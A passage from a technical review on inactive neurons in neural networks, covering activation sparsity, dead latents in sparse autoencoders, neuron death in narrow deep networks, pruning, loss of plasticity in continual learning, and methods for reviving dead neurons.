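Asghari and colleagues repeated the comparison in an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built from feed-forward layers, and in Transformer language models of three sizes. The table gives the average change over five runs when top-k replaces ReLU, measured in accuracy for the Mixer (higher is better) and perplexity for the Transformers (lower is better).

| Model and measure | Active | Expansion factor 4 | 8 | 16 |
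|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer, accuracy points | 10% | −0.28 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Mixer, accuracy points | 3% | −3.46 | −2.20 | −1.77 |
| Transformer of width 128, perplexity | 10% | −0.4% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| Transformer of width 128, perplexity | 3% | +3.3% | +3.3% | +2.9% |
| Transformer of width 256, perplexity | 10% | +0.7% | +0.4% | −0.6% |
| Transformer of width 256, perplexity | 3% | +4.6% | +3.5% | +1.6% |
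| Transformer of width 512, perplexity | 10% | −0.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| Transformer of width 512, perplexity | 3% | +2.2% | +1.2% | −0.2% |

Keeping 10% of the units active barely hurt performance in any of these models. In the smallest Transformer, this may be because the ReLU layers were already about that sparse, with 13%, 9% and 6% of units active at the three expansion factors. Keeping 3% active clearly hurt performance. The drop shrank as the layers widened in every model except the smallest Transformer, where it barely changed.

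These results are closer to those of Cetin and colleagues than they first appear. The L1 model lost almost no task accuracy with 0.5% of its neurons active, but its perplexity rose by 4.3%, about as much as in some of the Transformers with 3% active. The L1 model was also much larger, and its penalty let some tokens activate many more neurons than others, whereas top-k activates the same number for every token.

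Asghari and colleagues measured the accuracy cost of sparsity, not the number of dead units.

### How sparsity affects dead latents

In Roy and colleagues' image experiment, the share of dead latents rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D as the number of active latents fell from 500 to 50. The two measurements come from different stages of the same runs, so longer training could explain part of the rise. But 100 more epochs with 50 active latents barely changed the dead share, so sparsity is the more likely cause.

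With an L1 penalty instead of top-k, the dead shares were 41.7% and 90.6%. This doesn't show that L1 is worse at equal sparsity, because the schedule set the penalty's strength, not the number of active latents. The difference in dead latents wasn't visible in the reconstruction error or in a standard measure of how well the model separates an image's properties. On Shapes3D, the reconstruction error was 0.039 with top-k and 0.040 with L1, although L1 left only a quarter as many latents alive.

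Dead latents in a very sparse autoencoder can also be temporary. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained top-k autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts, with 16, 32 or 64 latents active. Dead latents appeared only with 16 active, and none remained at the end of training. But the nearly silent latents in *SynthSAEBench* persisted at a similar number of active latents. The number of active latents alone therefore doesn't determine how many stay dead, and a count taken early in training can be misleading.

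### Live count and live fraction

As a layer widens, its live fraction can fall even if its live count, the number of neurons in use, stays the same. If a task needs 50 neurons, a layer of 100 may have a live fraction of 50% and a layer of 1,000 only 5%.

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in agents that learned to play Pong. The image-processing layers had fixed random weights, and only the later layers learned. Norton varied the width of the first learned layer and counted a neuron as active if its mean activation was above 0.01.

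| Width | Active neurons | Live fraction | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 15.6% | 19.1 |
| 64 | 3 | 4.7% | 19.2 |
| 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 19.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 20.7 |
| 128 | 5 | 3.9% | 20.7 |
| 128 | 14 | 10.9% | 19.2 |

Each row is one agent, and a perfect reward is 21. A layer of 32 neurons and a layer of 128 both solved the game with 5 active neurons, so the live fraction was four times lower in the wider layer. But the second agent with 128 neurons used 14, and the averages for the three widths were 5, 5.7 and 9.5. Six agents are too few to tell whether the count stays constant or rises slowly with width. The results are evidence against a fixed fraction, though, because the narrowest layer had the highest live fraction.

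Norton attributes the small count to the simplicity of Pong, whose state takes about five numbers to describe. Under similar conditions, agents used 19 to 26 neurons for Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders, both more complex games. Roy and colleagues, however, found more dead latents on the more complex of their two image datasets. The number of dead units is therefore not a reliable measure of task difficulty.

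The live count depends on whether the image-processing layers are trained, as well as on the task. When those layers learned too, 58 to 64 of the 64 neurons were active in Pong. Even active neurons may not matter. Removing them reduced the Pong agents to the lowest possible score but had no effect on some agents trained on another game, Freeway.

A low live count can also limit performance. In a harder version of Pong that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, three agents using 5, 7 and 11 neurons in a layer of 64 scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. If widening a layer lowers the live fraction but keeps the live count and performance steady, the extra neurons are just unnecessary. If the live count also falls, something in training is killing neurons that the narrower layer used.

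The number of neurons active on each input behaves similarly. In the smallest Transformer that Asghari and colleagues trained, the share of ReLU neurons active on each token fell from 13% to 6% as the expansion factor rose from 4 to 16. Quadrupling the layer width from 512 to 2,048 neurons therefore less than doubled the number active, from about 67 to about 123.

### Wider autoencoders have more dead latents

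Sparse autoencoders show the same difference at a far larger scale. Gao and colleagues report that the share of dead latents grows with width, and cite the largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, in which 12 million of 34 million latents (35%) were alive. The smallest autoencoder in that study had only 1 million latents in total, so widening produced at least 12 times as many live latents, even though most of the added ones were dead.

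Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. When they initialised the encoder and decoder to match and added a loss for dead latents, 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that at most 3 of 16,384 latents (about 0.02%) were dead at any recorded checkpoint in a narrower autoencoder, also trained with an extra loss. The two studies used different models and data, so width may not explain the whole gap. Counting latents as dead if they haven't fired in 10 million tokens also overstates deaths more in a wider autoencoder.

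Wide autoencoders give each latent fewer examples to learn from. For activations from GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Each token updates about $k$ latents, so the average latent learns from a number of tokens proportional to

$$\frac{k\,n^{0.65}}{n} = k\,n^{-0.35}.$$

An autoencoder ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many training tokens, which is about 55% fewer tokens per latent. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break down at some width, since the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero.

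They also fitted a formula for how the reconstruction error depends on width and sparsity together:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term does not depend on $n$, so increasing the width cannot reduce it. For 131,072 latents with 32 active, the formula gives an error of 0.419, of which 0.199 comes from this term. Doubling the active latents to 64 lowers the error to 0.375, as does quadrupling the width while keeping 32 active. If reconstruction is the only goal, a small increase in $k$ is much more efficient than a large increase in $n$.

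But autoencoders are also meant to separate a model's features. Gao and colleagues found that latents were easiest to explain by patterns of tokens when the autoencoder was wide and few latents were active. Autoencoders recovered known features best at an intermediate $k$. The formula holds only when $k$ is well below the number of input dimensions. The researchers fitted it to autoencoders trained to avoid dead latents, so an autoencoder with half its latents dead will do worse than the formula predicts for its nominal width.

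### The smallest safe width

The calculation that showed why ten layers of two neurons usually lose their signal before training also works for other widths and depths. With zero biases and symmetric random weights, all $N$ neurons in the first layer are off for a given nonzero input with probability $2^{-N}$. If at least one is on, the next layer receives a nonzero input, and the same probability applies again. The signal survives all $L$ layers with probability $(1-2^{-N})^L$, so the probability that it dies somewhere is

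$$P(\text{signal lost}) = 1-(1-2^{-N})^L \;\approx\; L\,2^{-N} \quad\text{when this is small.}$$

The last column below gives the greatest depth that keeps the probability under 1%.

| Width $N$ | Signal lost within 20 layers | Greatest depth for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | none |
| 4 | 72.5% | none |
| 8 | 7.5% | 2 layers |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10 layers |
| 16 | 0.03% | 658 layers |
| 64 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10¹⁷ layers |

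Adding one neuron to every layer halves the risk that the network dies, so the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the depth. For 100 layers and a 1% risk, 14 neurons per layer are enough. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) proves upper and lower bounds that also show that a network of fixed width becomes almost certain to die as its depth increases, but that the depth can grow without limit if the width grows too.

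Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, derive the same formula and note that it overestimates how often a whole network is dead, because a network can output zero for one input and still respond to others. To check the formula, they drew a million random networks for each combination of width and depth. With ten layers, they estimated the probability of a dead network at about 1% for width 10, over 10% for width 5 and over 60% for width 3, while the formula gives 1%, 27% and 74%.

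They also trained ten-layer networks of width 2 to compute the absolute value of a number, and about 90% of them learned only to output a constant. These networks had no ReLU after the last layer, so nine layers could die, and the formula gives an upper limit of 92.5%. Once a layer is off for every input, no gradient reaches the weights in that layer or before it. Later layers can still learn, but only to output the best constant.

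Random biases do not remove the problem. With them, a layer after a dead one can output nonzero values, but these values are the same for every network input. A nonzero output therefore does not show that a signal has passed through the network.

The calculation does not carry over directly to a Transformer, which adds each block's input to its output, so the input still reaches the next block even if a feed-forward block is off. The limit matters mainly for small test networks and for deep networks without such shortcuts. At a width of 64 or more, dead neurons must have another cause.

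### When weight sparsity removes whole neurons

Setting weights to zero can also make a layer narrower. In *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity*, Lasby, Golubeva and colleagues (2023) studied RigL, a training method that regularly deletes the smallest weights in each layer and adds the same number of new connections where the gradients are largest. Above about 90% weight sparsity, RigL disconnected many neurons completely.

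The researchers then tested whether keeping these neurons would help by forcing every neuron in a layer to have the same number of incoming weights, so none could disappear. Above 90% sparsity, accuracy was clearly lower than RigL's. When they allowed neurons to disappear again, accuracy returned to RigL's level. Losing neurons was therefore not a fault of the method, because with so few weights available, a narrower layer with more connections per neuron worked better than a wide layer with hardly any per neuron.

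Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, and training keeps 1% of its 100,000 weights, which leaves 1,000. If all the neurons stay, each has one incoming weight and cannot combine two inputs, whereas if only 200 stay, each has five on average.

A neuron with few incoming weights is also more likely to be dead from the start. Inputs from ReLU neurons are never negative, so without a bias, a neuron that receives only such inputs can never fire if all $f$ of its incoming weights are negative. With symmetric random weights, this happens with probability $2^{-f}$, so about half of the neurons with one weight would be dead, but only about 3% of those with five. Normalising pre-activations, as most image networks do, avoids this problem, but the neuron still has few connections.

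Lasby and colleagues turned the observation into a rule for removing neurons. A connection counts as important if its weight is among the largest in the layer or, if the connection is missing, if its gradient is among the largest. When fewer than 30% of a neuron's allotted connections are important, the method removes the neuron and gives its connections to other neurons in the layer. The resulting networks were about as accurate as RigL's at up to 99% sparsity. The 30% threshold came from tests on small images, and the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet are from single runs.

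Researchers who train weight-sparse Transformers work at similar levels of sparsity. The two sparse models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* had about 99% and 98% of their weights at zero. The paper's explanations held up on new text for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in the first model and 9.6% in the second, compared with 1.5% in a dense counterpart of the second. One sparse model learned from program code and the other from simple stories, so the difference between their results does not show the effect of an extra percentage point of sparsity.

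*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* varied width and weight sparsity separately. At a fixed width, removing more weights made the model easier to understand but less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both easier to understand and more capable. Models with sparser weights also had sparser activations in the vectors that pass between layers.

None of these results includes a count of live neurons. Such a count would help because there may be a limit to how far a model can be widened at a fixed number of nonzero weights. Each doubling of the width halves the average number of connections per neuron, eventually leaving neurons with only one or two. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains hard, and that training them takes substantially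 more computation than ordinary training.

### Setting sparsity and width together

The following procedure applies to feed-forward layers and autoencoders. It adjusts one setting at a time and records the live count at every step.

1. **Start with a moderate setting.** For a feed-forward layer, an expansion factor of 4 with ReLU is a reasonable start. Train it briefly and record the loss, the live count and the number of neurons active per token. A network without shortcuts between layers also needs at least $\log_2(L/p)$ neurons per layer, where $L$ is its depth and $p$ the acceptable risk of losing a signal.

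2. **Increase the sparsity in steps.** With top-k, try 10%, 5%, 3% and 1% active. With an L1 penalty, adjust the coefficient until the layer reaches the same levels, because a given coefficient has a different effect at each width. The sample has to grow as the mean firing rate falls, to at least 30,000 tokens for 1% active.

3. **Stop when the loss exceeds its budget.** Set the acceptable increase in advance, and use the loss as well as task accuracy, which can hide a small decline. If the live count drops sharply before the loss rises, note the level at which it happens. The layer is losing spare capacity that it may need on other data.

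4. **Double the width twice, in separate runs.** Keep the number of active units constant in one run and the percentage constant in the other. For a layer of 8,192 neurons with 246 active (3%), the two runs would have 16,384 neurons with 246 and 492 active. Comparing them separates the benefit of a wider choice of neurons from that of having more of them active.

5. **Compare live counts, not live fractions.** The table applies to the run with a constant number of active units.

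| Live count after doubling the width | Loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Keep the wider layer if its memory cost is acceptable |
| Rises | Does not change | Check whether the added units duplicate existing ones |
| Does not change | Does not change | Return to the narrower layer |
| Does not change | Falls | Repeat with other random seeds before deciding |
| Falls | Rises or falls | Find out why units are dying before comparing widths |

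The number of tokens used to train an autoencoder should grow with its width $n$, roughly as $n^{0.65}$ if the trend that Gao and colleagues found applies. If a wider autoencoder is trained on too few tokens, it may have more dead latents only because it has not finished training.

The key quantity in a weight-sparse network is the average number of incoming connections per neuron, which equals the number of inputs multiplied by the fraction of weights kept. When this average falls to one or two, the training method should be able to remove whole neurons. The reported width should then be the number of neurons that remain connected.

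## Deciding whether inactive neurons harm training

A dead neuron adds nothing to the output, so it does harm only if the network would predict better, or learn faster later on, with that neuron working. A network may have all the neurons it needs for its present task but too few for the next one, so testing for harm to current predictions and testing for harm to later learning require different experiments.

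### Tests for current and later need

Deleting the inactive neurons tests whether the network's current performance depends on them. If they output exactly zero on every input, we already know that deleting them won't immediately change the network's output. The test is more informative if the threshold for inactivity is loose enough to include neurons that still contribute a little, or if training continues after the deletion, since some of the deleted neurons might otherwise have revived.

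Deleting dead neurons cannot show whether more working neurons would have helped. A network with 300 dead neurons should perform as well as the same network without them, because both have the same working capacity, even if that capacity is far too small. Detecting a shortage requires restoring the lost capacity and checking whether learning improves.

A clean experiment is to train three copies of one checkpoint on the same new data for the same number of steps. The first copy is unchanged, the second has its dead neurons deleted, and the third has them revived. If the revived copy learns faster than the unchanged one, the lack of working neurons was slowing learning. If the unchanged copy does better than the one with deletions, some dead neurons were probably reviving without help. The firing rates of the revived neurons also need checking, because if those neurons die again at once, the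 comparison can't show whether more working neurons would help.

Many studies compare an old network with a freshly initialised one on new data. This shows whether the old network has become worse at learning, but not why, because every weight differs between the two.

A correlation between dead neurons and poor performance does not show that the dead neurons caused it. Large updates can kill some neurons and destabilise the rest, and a network whose training has already gone wrong may lose neurons as a result. Sokar and colleagues varied the replay ratio, the number of training updates per step of a game, between 0.25 and 2. At higher ratios, more neurons went dormant and scores fell. But repeated updates on the same experience can also make an agent overfit to it, and the researchers called the link "difficult to assert conclusively".

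### Moving targets in reinforcement learning

Most of Sokar and colleagues' experiments used deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each possible action in a game. Training moves the estimate for an action towards a target,

$$y = r + d\,\max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state, $d$ a discount factor slightly below 1, and $\bar{Q}$ an older copy of the network itself. The targets therefore change as the network learns, even if the game stays the same. In the Atari games DemonAttack and Asterix, the share of neurons that output zero on every sampled state rose throughout training.

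To test whether the moving targets made neurons dormant, the researchers trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures. With fixed labels, the share of dormant neurons fell over 100 epochs. When they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, the share rose, with a jump at each shuffle. They then trained an agent on a fixed set of recorded games, and dormancy still grew, so changing inputs were not the main cause. When they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, dormancy declined.

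These controls help explain why neurons go dormant, but not whether dormancy harms training. In the deletion test mentioned earlier, Sokar and colleagues removed dormant neurons during training without lowering the agents' scores. They got the same result with agents that controlled simulated robots. The test doesn't show whether working neurons in their place would have been useful.

A further experiment tested whether a Q-network with many dormant neurons could still learn. The researchers trained it to copy the outputs of a better agent, which stayed fixed. Its performance got worse and more of its neurons went dormant, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. The old network had clearly lost some ability to learn, but its live neurons also differed from those of the new one, so dormancy may not explain the whole loss.

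The researchers got more direct evidence by reviving neurons. Reinitialising the dormant neurons raised scores on Atari games, while reinitialising random or highly active ones made performance collapse. On the simulated robots, revival brought no gain at the usual network width, which the researchers attributed to spare capacity. They checked this on one robot by halving the width, and revival then raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472. This result only weakly supports their explanation, because each group had five runs and the reported spreads were 953 and 648.

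### Long sequences of tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) followed networks through far longer sequences of tasks. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things, and losing it is different from forgetting old ones. In one sequence, each of 800 tasks used the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new order. The tasks were equally hard, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

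Accuracy rose over the first few tasks and then fell steadily. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the neurons were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, the share of dead neurons rose early to about 60% and stayed there, and the loss of plasticity was much worse. The effective rank of the activations, which estimates how many dimensions they fill, also fell, so the networks were losing diversity as well as live neurons.

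A second benchmark added five classes at a time to an image classifier's training data until all 100 were included. Up to 40 classes, the classifier did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's. The share of its neurons active on fewer than 1% of inputs had grown, and its representation again filled fewer dimensions.

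Dohare and colleagues regard dead neurons as one cause of the loss, but their comparison of training methods on the scrambled digits shows that there must be other causes. The table compares each method with ordinary training. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, an L2 penalty discourages large weights, and Shrink and Perturb shrinks all weights and adds a little noise to them. Continual backpropagation regularly reinitialises a few little-used neurons.

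| Method | Dead neurons | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Similar | Similar | Worse |
| L2 penalty | Kept rising | Lower | Reduced |
| Shrink and Perturb | Fewer | Lower | Almost none |
| Continual backpropagation | Almost none | Higher | None |

Dropout worsened the loss of plasticity without increasing the number of dead neurons, and the L2 penalty reduced the loss even though neurons kept dying. Low rank was not decisive either, since Shrink and Perturb nearly eliminated the loss with a lower rank than ordinary training. Continual backpropagation reduced the number of dead neurons, raised the rank and stopped the weights from growing, so we cannot tell from its success which of these changes mattered.

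### What work from 2025 and 2026 confirmed or disputed

In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) reran two of Dohare and colleagues' benchmarks and recorded the neurons' firing rates. Under ordinary training, many rates again fell towards zero as accuracy declined, which confirms the correlation. To test whether inactivity causes the decline, they also controlled firing directly by adding an offset to each neuron's pre-activation. They raised the offset slightly whenever the neuron fired too rarely and lowered it whenever the neuron fired too often.

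On the 100-class benchmark, keeping firing rates between 5% and 95% gave higher accuracy than retraining from scratch at each stage, and holding every neuron near 50% gave higher accuracy still. Because the intervention changes firing rates, this is stronger evidence that inactivity harms training than a correlation would be. But the intervention may also help in ways unrelated to inactivity. On a sequence of two-class image tasks, the 50% target raised accuracy by 0.99 percentage points in a ReLU network that already had normalisation and an L2 penalty and was losing little plasticity.

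The 50% target also can't be used in a network that has to stay sparse, because each input would activate half of its neurons. For such networks, the experiment supports keeping neurons alive but gives no reason to make them all fire often.

Robine and colleagues also found a problem that a count of dead neurons misses. A ReLU neuron that fires on every input passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it adds no nonlinearity. On the two-class tasks, Sokar and colleagues' method of recycling dormant neurons removed most of the near-zero firing rates but left many neurons firing on 75–95% of inputs. It also gave lower accuracy than the other remedies tested. The term "dormant" can be confusing, because *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses it for neurons that are positive on every input and calls those that are always zero "dead".

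Dohare and colleagues linked the loss of plasticity to growing weights, but Robine and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the 100-class benchmark. Of the eight methods they compared, the two with the most dormant neurons ended with the smallest weights. A likely reason is that dead neurons get no gradient, so weight decay shrinks their weights unopposed. If so, average weight size partly reflects how many neurons are alive.

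In language models, dead neurons explain even less of the plasticity loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested eight Transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models cycled through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, measured how quickly its error fell, and then discarded the copy.

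Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, and larger models held out longer. The researchers fitted the onset as

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the languages also lost plasticity in the end, so abrupt changes in the data are not necessary.

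Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a neuron as dormant if its average activation was at most 1% of the layer's mean. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth layer became dormant, and in the 106-million-parameter model nearly 80% of those in the tenth did. But in the 12-million-parameter model, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while the model's ability to learn Vietnamese kept getting worse. Dormancy may contribute to the decline in learning in the larger models, but something else must be contributing in the 12-million-parameter model.

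Other results narrow the conditions under which the loss appears. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that when networks also trained on stored past examples, only a Transformer avoided the loss. However, the language models above show that Transformers can also lose plasticity over longer training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Dohare and colleagues still saw severe loss in ReLU networks on slowly changing data, though these networks had only five hidden neurons.

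Weight growth is a rival explanation for stalled learning, and it can occur with every neuron active. *SingularClip* points out that when normalisation makes a network's output independent of the overall size of its weights, doubling the weights halves the gradient. As the weights grow, each update therefore changes the network less.

Liu and colleagues came closest to a dose-response test. They varied how many neurons they reset, producing four agents with different shares of neurons that received very small gradients. The larger this share, the worse the agent performed at making a simulated dog walk. This supports the view that reinforcement learning suffers when neurons cannot learn, but the neurons with small gradients are often not the ones with low activity.

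### Fixed data and spare neurons

A network trained on fixed data can lose many neurons with little harm. The sparse language model that Cetin and colleagues recommend kept almost all of its task accuracy with over 30% of its neurons dead. Its slightly higher perplexity could come entirely from letting so few neurons fire per token, rather than from the dead neurons.

Training a narrower model would help to show whether the 1,690 dead neurons in each layer mattered. It would have only as many neurons per layer as the sparse model uses, about 3,942, with the same number active per token. If its loss is the same as the sparse model's, the dead neurons use memory but don't reduce quality.

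Good accuracy at the end of training is weak evidence of how well a model will learn later. The model trained on about 30 billion tokens. By Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula, a model of its size would start to lose plasticity at roughly 2.5 trillion tokens, over 80 times as many. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from smaller models with a different activation function and no L1 penalty, but it suggests that any effect on later learning could easily have gone unnoticed.

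Neurons can also die when training targets are fixed, although their loss may be less serious in that case. Sokar and colleagues saw dormancy fall during training on fixed labels, but *Maxwell's Demon at Work* reports a sharp early rise in a larger image classifier, also trained on fixed labels. The two experiments used different networks and optimisers.

### Encouraging neurons to die

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues turned neuron death into a pruning method called Demon Pruning (DemP). During training, it penalises the learned scales of the normalisation layers and adds a little random noise to the weights of live neurons, both of which make neurons die for the reasons given earlier. The penalty rises gradually and then decays, so the surviving neurons have time to recover.

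By default, the method removes neurons that are silent on a sample of training images every 1,000 steps. A sample of 512 images was enough for small-image tasks, and 2,048 was enough for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Since the network gets smaller as it trains, later steps need less computation.

The table gives the results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet with Adam. At each level of weight sparsity, it includes the more accurate of the rival methods that remove whole neurons. Training time is relative to the unpruned network.

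| Method | Weights removed | Neurons removed | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 0% | 74.98% | 1.00 |
| DemP | 80.1% | 61.8% | 71.52% | 0.81 |
| EarlySNAP | 80.4% | 51.7% | 68.67% | 0.95 |
| DemP | 89.9% | 74.1% | 66.34% | 0.61 |
| EarlyCroP-S | 90.4% | 66.6% | 64.20% | 0.82 |

At about 80% weight sparsity, DemP cut training time by 19% and the operations needed to classify an image by 51%, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points. At 90%, the reductions were 39% and 66%, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. The competing methods did not use DemP's penalty schedule, which may account for part of its advantage. With gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam, the advantage was smaller, and on one network, VGG-16, other methods did better at high sparsity.

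The loss of accuracy comes from killing neurons, not from removing them once they are dead. When the researchers trained a smaller classifier with Adam, accuracy and sparsity were almost the same whether they removed dead neurons immediately or left them in place. This agrees with Sokar and colleagues' deletion test. Neurons that have died under a penalty are usually safe to remove, but a stronger penalty also kills neurons that the network could have used.

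### Dead latents as a measure of another network

DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, asked whether the number of unused units in a sparse autoencoder predicts how well the underlying Q-network performs. DuPlessie trained 24 Q-networks to play Ms. Pacman and then fitted a sparse autoencoder to a 512-neuron layer of each. Each autoencoder had 2,048 latents, with 50 active per input. About 70–85% of the latents never fired over 2,500 games.

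The average scores of the Q-networks ranged from 358 to 2,411. The best networks tended to have autoencoders with a moderate number of live latents, while networks with very few or very many did worse. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points explained 33% of the variation in scores, or 27% after adjusting for the number of terms ($p = 0.015$). DuPlessie fitted and evaluated the curve on the same networks, so it may predict less well for new ones.

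The dead latents belong to the autoencoder, so they are not evidence that the Q-network has dead neurons. They reflect the shape of the Q-network's activations and how well the autoencoder trained. The experiments on protein models showed that a large constant offset in the activations can kill most latents by itself. Each Q-network had only one autoencoder, so we can't tell how much the number of dead latents would change if the autoencoder were retrained.

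Each autoencoder also learned from different data, because it was trained on the games its own Q-network had played. A better player may survive longer and reach more varied positions, which would activate more latents. That could explain why scores first rise with the live count, but not why they then fall. Running all 24 networks on the same recorded positions would remove this difference. Without that comparison, an unusual count is a reason to inspect a network more closely, but it is not evidence that inactive units made the network play badly.

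### A decision rule

The right response depends on what will happen to the network next.

| Setting | Test | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, no later training | Compare the loss with that of a narrower network and, at equal sparsity, one with fewer dead neurons | Prevent deaths if the network with fewer dead neurons has a lower loss; otherwise use the narrower layer |
| Changing data or moving targets | At intervals, train copies on a held-out task, with and without revived neurons | Revive neurons if learning has slowed and the revived copy does better |
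| Later fine-tuning | Fine-tune the final checkpoint, a revived copy and an earlier checkpoint on the new data | Revive if that copy does better; if only the earlier checkpoint does, look for another cause |
| Planned pruning | Remove dead neurons during training and compare accuracy with the unpruned network | Weaken the penalty if accuracy falls below the agreed limit |

When the training data changes over time, each test on the held-out task should use the same training budget, and the copies trained for it should be discarded afterwards. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' set-up, these tests added 5 billion tokens to every 40 billion, or 12.5%. A shorter test may be enough to compare copies of the same checkpoint, but the differences can be small. In their 53-million-parameter model, early training on other languages improved the Vietnamese measure by only about 0.5%, so single runs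 could mislead.

Before fine-tuning, it is safer to leave dead neurons in place until a sample of the new data has passed through the network, since some may respond to it. Dohare and colleagues expect only small gains from preserving plasticity when a network learns just a few more tasks. The risk of poorer fine-tuning grows with the length of the original training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work by Springer and colleagues in which one-billion-parameter models fine-tuned less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

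## Bringing dead neurons back into use

A dead neuron must fire on some inputs to come back into use, and its output must then reduce the loss, or training may silence it again. Some remedies replace the neuron's weights, some give it a gradient while it is silent, and others prevent it from dying. If the optimiser or an offset in the inputs is killing neurons, it is better to correct that first, since revived neurons would otherwise die from the same cause.

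### Adding noise to dead gates

In the sparse language model of Cetin and colleagues, the dead neurons had gates that were negative on every token. The researchers revived them by changing only their gate weights. After every training step, they replaced the column $w_j$ of $W_g$ for each dead neuron with

$$w_j \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,w_j + \lambda\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

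where $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the standard deviation of the model's initial weights.

Shrinking $w_j$ cannot change the sign of the gate's pre-activation, so the noise does the reviving. A neuron that stays silent gets the same treatment after the next step. Its old weights shrink to $0.9^n$ of their size after $n$ such steps, while the noise builds up. If the old weights were about as large as fresh ones, the two parts are equal after about 14 steps. The noise levels off at a standard deviation of

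$$\frac{\lambda\,\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(1-\lambda)^2}} \approx 0.23\,\sigma .$$

The paper describes this as returning the gate weights to their initial state, but they end up less than a quarter of their initial size. This probably helps, because the neuron's other weights are unchanged. It adds its old output vector as soon as the gate opens, and smaller gate weights limit the disturbance.

The table compares this treatment with the standard penalty and with the delayed one, which starts after 5,000 steps and takes another 5,000 to reach full strength.

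| Training | L1 coefficient | Active neurons | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% | – |
| Standard penalty | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% | 17.9% |
| Standard penalty and reinitialisation | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Delayed penalty | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% | 1.9% |

Reinitialisation almost eliminated dead neurons without noticeably slowing training. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, but this is weak evidence that the model learned better. The cross-entropy, which training minimises directly, did not improve, and Cetin and colleagues give only one result per setting. They treat differences of up to 0.3 points between their sparse and dense models as random. Scores on single tasks vary more. In their smallest model, adding the penalty lowered one score by 3.6 points and raised another by 1.9.

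The number of neurons active per token also stayed at 29. Reviving neurons therefore spread the same amount of activity across more neurons, and the mean firing rate of live neurons fell from about 0.74% to 0.51%. Cetin and colleagues suggest that keeping neurons alive might allow stronger penalties, but they report no run that combines the two.

The treatment may also damage useful neurons that fire rarely, because it applies to any neuron that is silent for one step of about a million tokens. A neuron that fires on average once in a million tokens is silent in about 35 of every 100 steps. Those 35 treatments would shrink its gate weights to 2.5% of their original size unless gradients from the other steps rebuilt them. Waiting for 10 silent steps in a row before treating a neuron would avoid most of this damage.

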